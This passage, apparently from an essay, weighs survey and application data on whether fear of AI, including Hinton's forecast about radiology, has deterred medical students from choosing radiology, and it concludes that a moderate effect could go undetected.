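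Surveys of medical students suggest more influence than the application figures do. About one in six Canadian respondents said that radiology would have been their first choice but anxiety about AI had stopped them from considering it, according to AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*. In a US survey of 463 students, 17.7% ranked radiology first, compared with 21.4% who would have done so without the influence of AI, a relative fall of 17% (AuntMinnie, *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*). *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* found a smaller response among 281 students, of whom 9.6% said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI and 34% said they might.

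These surveys ask students to guess what they would have done otherwise. The US survey also seems to have attracted people interested in radiology, since only about one US senior in 20 usually applies. If AI had deterred 17% of all would-be applicants, the share of US seniors applying in 2023 would have been about 7.1% without it, slightly above the 2009 peak. That is possible, because radiologists' pay has risen. Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts their average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015.

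Radiology applications can also rise along with fear of AI. The share of students who thought new technology would limit jobs in radiology rose from 50% in 2017 to 71% in 2021, according to Murphy in *Concerns about the future of AI are deterring students from pursuing radiology*, yet 2021 also had the most applicants of those five years. Fear of AI also doesn't by itself show Hinton's influence. A doctor in training who wrote about the forecast for The New Republic recalls that the late 2010s were full of articles predicting the end of radiology. He was still in college when Hinton spoke, so any effect on students his age would have appeared in applications only years later.

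The data therefore rule out a collapse in radiology training, but a moderate effect on who chose radiology could easily go undetected. Such an effect would have changed the number of new radiologists very little, because hospitals have filled at least 98% of their second-year posts in diagnostic radiology every year since 2022. It would be hard to detect even in a randomised trial. If 5.9% of students would normally apply, a 17% relative fall is a drop of 1 percentage point, and detecting it would take about 8,700 students in each group. The two groups together would include almost as many students as graduate from US medical schools in a year, and half of them would have to avoid hearing the forecast.
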